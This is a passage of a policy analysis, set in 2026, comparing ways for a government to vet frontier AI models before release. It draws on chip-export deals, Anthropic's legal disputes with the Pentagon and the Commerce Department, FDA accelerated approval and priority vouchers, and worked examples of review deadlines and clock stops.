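
The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that vetting models before release would let an administration extract concessions from developers, because they would need only the government's approval to start earning revenue. The size of the concession depends on the cost of waiting. In the earlier example of a model that earns $10 million a day, the developer would give up almost anything worth less than $300 million to avoid a 30-day delay. An official who must approve every model that passes a published test has much less power to demand concessions.

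The clearest recent bargain of this kind involved AI chips. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within earlier export limits. In July the government said it would grant licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. He said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated the figure down.

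In December Trump offered to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for 25%. The terms became more formal in January 2026:

- The Commerce Department considers applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- A company's shipments to China can't exceed half of what it sells to American customers.
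- The government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

In late February Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200 chips for Chinese customers. Nvidia had earned nothing from them yet and didn't know whether China would allow the chips in.

The payment does not reduce the danger. A chip that would help the Chinese military is just as useful to it after the US government has taken a quarter of the price, and if a chip wouldn't help, there is no security reason to withhold it. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and that the public may as well share the profit. The government also charges for radio spectrum, but Congress authorised those auctions and the prices are public.

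The August deal was legally doubtful too. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. But a court could rule on the deal only if somebody sued, and the companies that were paying had little reason to sue because they wanted the licences.

There is no evidence that officials asked Anthropic or OpenAI for money, or for anything plainly unrelated to safety, during the 2026 reviews. The closest example is Anthropic's promise of computing power for government research, which could well serve safety. But nobody has published the full terms, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly make a model's release conditional on political demands about what it says.

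### The companies that had read the framework

A secret procedure gives a commercial advantage to developers that know it. A developer that has read the federal framework can schedule the 30 days of government access and knows which offices to call, while others have to guess.

On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups complained about this to the president. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories and could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, which usually opposes regulation, and Public Citizen, which usually wants more of it. Gold reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.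 Stan (2026) made the same point about who had been included in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

The choice of early customers has a similar problem. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 never defines a "trusted partner". The law firm A&O Shearman therefore advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" and position themselves to be chosen. With published criteria, companies could qualify by meeting them instead.

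Part of the complaint is weaker than it sounds, because many of the excluded companies have nothing to comply with for now. The framework exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and few small companies train closed models at the frontier. Size seems to have mattered more than openness, since according to 高 the August briefing included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all campaign for open models.

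Nobody has yet identified a company that lost a launch or a customer because it hadn't read the document. Evidence of such a loss may come from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes its suit of 1 September, which seeks the framework, the government's legal basis for it and the names of the participating companies.

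### Anthropic's other disputes

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department imposed the June export controls. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, then sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts the use of its products by the military and defence contractors. The Pentagon relied on two statutes for the designation, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as the think tank AEI explains.

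| Action against Anthropic | Department | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation under the first statute | Defense | A federal judge in San Francisco ruled it unlawful in August |
| Supply-chain designation under the second statute | Defense | An appeals court in Washington upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce | The government lifted them a week after a customer sued |

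The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract immediately after calling the company a threat. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Lin had told the government's lawyers in July that their position was "really troubling".

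The appeals court, however, upheld the other designation. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain.

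Neither ruling was about the export controls. The suspicion that the controls were part of the same dispute rests mostly on officials' behaviour. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes as speculation the idea that officials were targeting Anthropic, and suggests that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and how to fix it.

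The controls may also have an innocent explanation. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only when it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's claim that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause. Two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

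Officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI by giving Anthropic an order instead of a request. Some of them had a motive to do so, but nobody has shown that it was the reason. A published threshold would have made the question much easier to settle, because outsiders could have asked whether Fable 5 had failed a test that its competitors passed.

### Rules that suit incumbents

Publishing the criteria doesn't end favouritism, because companies can influence what goes into them. In December Axios reported that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules supposed to restrain it. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing a year earlier.

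Capture can work through fixed costs. A $20 million compliance programme costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Large companies can also ask for tests that suit the methods they already use. A newcomer with a different and perhaps safer approach would then have to adopt those methods or fail the tests.

Approval requirements can last long after the conditions that prompted them have changed, as they have for American hospitals. In 1974 Congress pressed states to require a "certificate of need" before anyone built or expanded a hospital. Insurers then largely reimbursed hospitals for whatever they spent, so unnecessary beds drove up costs. Payment methods changed in the 1980s, and Congress repealed the federal requirement in 1986, but most states still have certificate-of-need laws. In many of those states, existing hospitals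 can object to a competitor's application.

The charge against Anthropic is only partly convincing. Its June framework would exempt companies below its revenue and spending thresholds, including a typical start-up. Amodei's waiting period would bind whichever company had the most capable new model, which could easily be Anthropic. But a challenger about to overtake the leaders would face the same wait and have less experience with evaluators. Amodei could sincerely fear the technology and still benefit from the plan, so it is more useful to ask whom each clause would burden than to guess at his motives.

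Large companies can also benefit when officials have open discretion. Just Security's essay on the executive order argues that companies confident of their access to the White House may gain more from influencing its decisions than from comprehensive legislation. When an agency writes a rule, competitors can at least read the draft and object.

That opportunity to object takes time, which is one reason rules become outdated. According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can usually take up to 90 days to review a draft of a major federal rule, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency spends writing the rule and answering comments. Changing the rule later normally means repeating them. OpenAI released Astra about two months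 after GPT-5.6, so at that pace three more models could appear while an agency was replacing an obsolete test. Congress can allow a faster procedure, and emergencies are exempt, but rivals then have less chance to object.

### What courts can review

When an authority refuses a model under published criteria, a judge can check the refusal against those criteria. The developer can produce its test results and argue that they meet the threshold. Federal courts can also strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its evidence. Bechtel defeated the FCC's scoring formula on this ground. An agency applying a vague standard must still give reasons, but judges are less likely to second-guess them, particularly on national security.

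An agency also needs legal authority, and Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to restrict frontier models in general. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates a question of major economic or political significance. Since 2024, judges have stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. A compulsory licensing regime would therefore need a new statute, whereas a voluntary framework largely avoids the question of authority.

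The courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models. In the 1990s they sided with Daniel Bernstein, who had needed a State Department licence to publish an encryption program, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. The digital rights group EFF argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same concerns. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They doubt that courts would protect a model's weights, which give instructions to a machine and don't communicate ideas between people.

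If courts did treat licensing as a restraint on speech, the regime would generally need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Case-by-case approval without a deadline would lack the first two. Rules that don't depend on the content of speech don't need these safeguards, but a test for instructions on making biological weapons plainly does depend on content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could succeed. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid training for terrorist groups without proof that the groups were about to attack.

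The June directive was much harder to challenge, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary review. A challenger has to argue that the government exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives some support to the first argument. The Commerce Department cited a rule on military-intelligence users from listed countries, then applied its order to every foreign national. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although users never receive the weights. Rozenshtein finds the government's position at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology.

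The department made the decision without consulting other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no such consultation was required.

Legion LegalTech, a customer, filed the first lawsuit, asking a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Its main argument, according to War on the Rocks, was that no law the government might invoke authorised the order. The government lifted the controls a week later. Courts seldom rule on orders that have already ended, so a short enough control may never get a full hearing.

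OpenAI would have had an even weaker case over GPT-5.6, because it had agreed to a request. There was no public order to cancel and no official statement of reasons to test against evidence, and OpenAI would have had to prove that the request was really a threat. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, dislikes all approval regimes but considers this informal version worse than a formal one, because it is untraceable and almost impossible to dispute.

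Courts can sometimes recognise that an informal request works as an order. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission began writing to book distributors about titles it considered objectionable, and a police officer usually visited afterwards. The commission had no power to ban a book, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled that it was running an unconstitutional system of censorship. However, the commission had put its requests in writing, and the publishers were willing to sue. The distributor who received the letters had quietly stopped selling the books.

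## Designs that combine dates with judgement

A law can let officials judge each model and still limit how long they take, require written reasons and make a refusal expire. American merger reviews come close to this. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. The agency handling the case can extend the wait once by asking for more documents, usually until 30 days after the companies supply them. If the agency still objects, it has to go to court; otherwise the companies can merge.

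The limit is weaker in practice because merging companies often sign "timing agreements", in which they promise to wait longer. They would rather wait than risk being sued by an agency that is short of time. A frontier developer that will face the same officials with its next model would feel similar pressure to waive a deadline. Congress could forbid waivers, or at least make officials publish them.

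### Clock stops and defaults

If reviewers can stop the clock a limited number of times, for a limited period, they have time to follow up a surprise and the developer still knows the longest it could wait. A 45-day review with one stop of up to 30 days takes at most 75 days. But reviewers who find a second surprise have to decide without following it up. If they use the stop in the first week to chase missing paperwork, they will also have none left for a serious finding. To prevent that, the law could start the clock only when the developer has supplied everything on a published list and testers have working access to the model.

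The better default at expiry depends on how much damage an unreviewed model could do. Suppose a developer and its customers lose $20 million for each day that a good model is delayed, and one unreviewed model in 50 has a flaw that does harm until somebody fixes it. Release by default is then cheaper only if a flawed model does less than about $1 billion of harm a day:

$20 million ÷ 0.02 = $1 billion.

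A flawed model is unlikely to do much harm in the hands of 20 known companies, but a publicly released one could do far more if it helped somebody start an epidemic. A law could therefore allow release to selected partners by default but bar public release until officials approve it.

### Staged access

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes releasing frontier models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Tiered release gives defenders a head start and lets the developer watch how a small group uses the model.

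However, a partner stage with no observed serious incidents is weak evidence that a public release will be safe. Suppose 20 companies each run 1,000 sessions a day for 14 days and nobody sees a serious incident. By a standard approximation, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 280,000 (at 95% confidence). If the public then ran 10 million sessions a day, that rate would produce about 107 serious incidents daily. This estimate also assumes that the public uses the model as the partners did, although a criminal would use it very differently from a bank checking its own network.

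Each stage also needs its own end date, which the partner stage in Executive Order 14409 lacks. A simple schedule might give government testers 30 days and partners another 30, then open the model to the public unless officials had found a listed type of problem. Developers update their models often. If every update had to go back to the first stage, they would put off small fixes, including safety fixes. OpenAI suggests clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

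### Accelerated approval of drugs

The FDA has given conditional permission to sell drugs since 1992 under its accelerated approval programme. The U.S. Code section *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the agency approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA can require the company to run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients benefit, and can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

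Companies have often been slow to finish these trials. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre granted up to the end of 2021. By May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one late trial. Four had trials that were five to nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with late trials.

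Two-thirds of the unfinished trials were still on schedule. The record on withdrawals is more worrying. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn about 36 approvals, or 13% of the total. Half of those withdrawals came after January 2021, about as many in under two years as in the previous 28. The FDA had the power to withdraw approvals all along, but many withdrawals came only after it began reviewing cancer drugs whose trials had failed.

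Recruiting patients for a trial is hard when the drug is already on sale. The Alzheimer's Association's *Does new Alzheimer's drug work?* quotes the researcher Donna Wilcock asking why anyone would risk getting a placebo when a doctor could prescribe the drug. A company with doubts about its drug also has little reason to hurry. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that later won regular approval, and found that trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. Companies may hurry when they expect good results, but a large benefit also shows up sooner in a trial, so the pattern doesn't prove that companies deliberately delayed the slower trials.

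### Aduhelm

The most disputed accelerated approval was for Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain, but its two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. In November 2020, none of the FDA's outside advisers voted to recommend ordinary approval.

House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Maloney and Pallone Release Staff Report on Review, Approval, and Pricing* (2022) describes how the FDA considered Aduhelm for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route. It approved the drug three weeks later, on 7 June 2021, because of its effect on amyloid. Several advisers resigned in protest. Supporters of the approval could point out that patients had few other treatments and little time. But earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to help patients, which made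 amyloid a doubtful surrogate.

FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019. The full number of meetings is unknown because the agency lacked a "clear record" of them. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's advisers, and the FDA later judged this inappropriate in its own review. Close contact can help reviewers understand a product, but in this case it also left outsiders unable to tell how officials had reached a decision that their advisers opposed.

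When the FDA approved Aduhelm, it required Biogen to run a confirmatory trial with set deadlines. According to BioPharma Dive, Biogen had until 2029 to finish testing and until 2030 to submit its final report, and could sell the drug in the meantime. Aduhelm initially cost $56,000 a year. In April 2022, Medicare decided to pay for it only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. In January 2024, Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial, for reasons unrelated to safety. The trial ended without showing whether the drug helped patients. The threat of losing an approval doesn't give a company a reason to finish a trial if it no longer wants to keep the approval.

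Biogen and its partner Eisai fared better with Leqembi, another drug that clears amyloid. They had already finished a large trial showing a modest benefit when the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in January 2023. The FDA granted full approval six months later.

### The 2022 reforms

Congress tightened the FDA's accelerated approval programme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the trial's conditions by the day of approval, and these may include milestones and a target date for completion. If it doesn't require a trial, it must publish its reasons. Companies must report on their progress every 180 days, and the FDA must publish what they report.

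The reforms also gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing an approval, for example when a trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently. The agency must first give the company notice, an explanation, a meeting and a chance to appeal in writing. It must also invite public comments. The appeal goes to the commissioner or to a senior official who took no part in proposing the withdrawal. None of these steps has a deadline.

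In a study of confirmatory trials described by HCPLive, researchers wrote that manufacturers had faced "few consequences for delays" and thought it was too early to tell whether the reforms would change that. Officials also still decide when to seek a second opinion. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a later review of 24 drugs, found that the FDA had approved three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to its internal council on accelerated approval. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation unimplemented in May 2026.

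Even after the reforms, a late trial doesn't automatically end an approval. The FDA has to start the withdrawal and defend it. Congress could instead have made each approval expire on a set date unless the company produced the evidence. That would give companies a strong reason to finish their trials, but patients could lose a good drug because recruitment was slow.

An expiring permission would suit a frontier model better in one respect, because a developer can shut down a model within hours if it hosts the model on its own computers. But the longer a model is on sale, the more customers depend on it and the harder it is for officials to let the permission lapse. Officials would find it easier to enforce a condition during a 90-day partner stage than after a year of public use. If the developer has released the weights, nobody can enforce an expiry date.

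### The FDA's priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA offered faster reviews to companies it would choose. Its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months, compared with at least six months for its other priority reviews. A drug must serve one of five national priorities, such as a large unmet medical need, American manufacturing or affordability. Many drugs could meet that test, so officials must choose among them. American Action Forum, a think tank, calls the program largely discretionary and reports warnings that it could turn drug regulation into a series of one-off deals.

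McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, notes concerns that the FDA was favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices, in awarding vouchers. In April 2026 Trump signed an executive order promoting psychedelic treatments, and six days later the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing them.

The promised dates were also less firm than they looked. FDA's *FAQs* tell new voucher holders to submit manufacturing data and draft labels at least 60 days before the full application, so the process takes three to four months even with a final review of one or two. The FDA also reserved the right to extend a review "as needed", in effect a clock stop with no limit.

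Reviewers soon used that freedom to delay decisions on four drugs, Reuters reported in January 2026. One was Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, which they held for more than a month after reports of serious side effects and a death. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of health policy, called the FDA's willingness to wait "a very good sign". The delays probably protected patients, but they also showed companies that the voucher's main benefit was uncertain.

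Another delayed drug was bitopertin, Disc Medicine's treatment for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful. It lowered the level of the substance that causes the disease. According to Tablets & Capsules' *FDA Issues CRL for Disc Rare Disease Drug, Despite National Priority Voucher*, the FDA refused accelerated approval because the trials hadn't shown that this reduction predicted a benefit to patients. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* reports that the refusal took four months and relied on information the FDA already had when it awarded the voucher. Officials had chosen the drug for its importance, which was a poor guide to whether its evidence was ready for a two-month review.

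By November 2026 the FDA had awarded vouchers for 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. The first approval came only in December 2025, so it is too early to know whether these drugs are less safe than others. Some people inside and outside the agency expected trouble. RAPS cites an Associated Press report that managers had told reviewers they could skip critical steps. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, calls the target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" in RAPS's *DIA*.

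The programme may already be over. Its founder, Commissioner Marty Makary, left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the programme, although the health department says it is continuing. Congress never wrote the vouchers into law, and the law professor Patricia Zettler told BioSpace in February that a future administration might not honour them. By contrast, the FDA's ordinary target dates have stayed in place through many changes of commissioner, because Congress renews them every five years along with the fees that pay the reviewers.

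### Deadlines without staff

A deadline doesn't help if the reviewers can't do the work in time. Suppose an agency has one testing team, which needs 30 days for each model, and three developers submit models on the same day. The law allows 45 days. By then the team has tested the first model, is halfway through the second and hasn't started the third. If the law allows release once the deadline passes, the third model reaches the public untested. If the law still requires approval, the third developer waits until day 90.

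CAISI is closer to this position than the FDA is. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and considers that too little to assess models systematically. He calls for at least $100 million a year, as do the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and the June draft of the *Great American AI Act*. In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review one new drug application with clinical data, so CAISI's budget would cover about three such fees. The FDA collects more than $1 billion a year in fees from drug companies, which helps pay for thousands of staff.

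The FDA does review more products, approving about 50 new drugs in a typical year. But OpenAI alone released six models between July and September 2026, counting smaller versions, and CAISI has testing agreements with four other leading developers. If CAISI had to test 30 models a year, it would have $500,000 for each, including salaries and computing. With a budget of $100 million, it would have $3.3 million for each. The government can do more than CAISI's budget alone would allow, because the NSA and other agencies also test models.

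Fees could pay for a larger staff. A developer that loses $10 million per day of delay would gain from paying a $5 million fee that shortened its review by a day. A law could also tie the fee income to on-time decisions, as the FDA's does, though an agency that depends on such income may hurry its reviews. Even with more money, hiring testers would take time, since few people can do this work and AI companies pay them very well. OpenAI suggests faster hiring, competitive pay, temporary government posts for industry researchers, and access to classified computers.

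### Halts that expire and criteria that change on schedule

A review carries less risk if officials can also stop a model afterwards. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would make emergency restrictions expire. Expiry protects a developer from an order that can no longer be justified, but the danger may outlast the order. If a repair takes 100 days and each order lasts 45, officials have to issue three orders, and busy officials may copy their earlier reasons. Requiring each renewal to describe what the developer has repaired since the previous order would make copying harder.

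A right of appeal also needs a deadline for the hearing. The controls on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, before any court had ruled on them. If a judge had to hear the case within, say, 10 days, officials would need to have their evidence ready when they signed the order, and they might then wait too long to act on a real danger. A law could let them act at once on preliminary evidence but require stronger evidence at the hearing.

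Halts also make it safer to keep criteria fixed for a while. Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers its rules cover. Tests of dangerous capabilities would need revising more often, since OpenAI released its next major model about two months after GPT-5.6. An agency could revise its tests every six months and apply the new ones only to models submitted afterwards. Developers would then know which tests they faced, and officials could use a halt if a model passed an outdated test but was plainly dangerous. The agency should expect a rush of submissions just before a stricter test took effect, and would need enough staff to handle it.

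### A finding on day 38

Suppose a developer submits a model for a 45-day review and plans to launch it on day 46. Each day of delay costs the developer $10 million. On day 38, testers get the model to break into a well-defended practice network despite its safeguards. The developer objects that older models already on sale can do the same. Testers need 12 days to check this claim, so they will know on day 50. If the claim is false, the developer needs 15 days to build a new classifier, and testers need another 5 to check it.

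**Release by default.** Officials have a week to refuse the model on disputed evidence. If they don't, it goes on sale on day 46. This gives the developer a reason to keep arguing and to put off building the classifier until it loses the argument. If the flaw proves real after release, the developer starts work on day 50 and the classifier is in place on day 71, after the public has had the flawed model for 25 days. Under this rule, officials will run their most important tests in the first week, and may refuse doubtful models just to prevent their automatic release.

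Under a **bar by default**, waiting costs the developer money, so it builds the classifier while it argues. Starting on day 38 instead of day 50 could save it 12 days, or $120 million. If the classifier costs $5 million, starting early is worthwhile when the flaw has more than about a 4% chance of being real. The earliest launch is day 51 if the developer wins the argument and day 59 if it loses. Knowing this from day 1, the developer would test the older models itself and submit the results with its application. But officials have no deadline after day 45.

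If the law allows **one clock stop of up to 30 days**, officials stop the clock on day 38, with seven days left, and give their reasons. They must restart it when they have the evidence they asked for, or on day 68 at the latest, so they have to decide by day 75. The developer again builds the classifier while it argues. From day 1, it can plan on launching by day 76 and losing no more than $300 million, provided that officials approve. Officials will save their one stop for a serious finding. If they make a second serious finding on day 60, they can't stop the clock again, so the law still needs a default.

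**Open-ended discretion.** Officials can wait for the comparison, ask for more tests or approve the model that afternoon. The developer doesn't know whether winning the argument would end the review, so it may drop a good argument and build the classifier anyway. It might also offer concessions, as Anthropic did in June. From the start, it would show officials the model, stay in touch with their superiors and avoid optional tests that could prolong the review. Officials can follow up every finding, which is valuable if the model is dangerous.

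| Rule | Last day to decide | Launch if the developer is right | Launch if the flaw is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by default | Day 45 | Day 46 | Day 46, with the flaw fixed on day 71 |
| Bar by default | None in practice | Day 51 at the earliest | Day 59 at the earliest |
| One 30-day clock stop | Day 75 | Days 51 to 58 | Days 59 to 66 |
| Open-ended discretion | None | Day 51 or later, unless officials drop the matter | Probably day 59 or later |

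The clock stop works well here partly because the comparison takes only 12 days. If it took 40, the result would arrive on day 78, three days after the final date, and officials would again have to decide using disputed evidence. Before choosing the length of the stop, Congress would need to know how long such follow-up tests usually take. CAISI could start recording this now, during the voluntary reviews.
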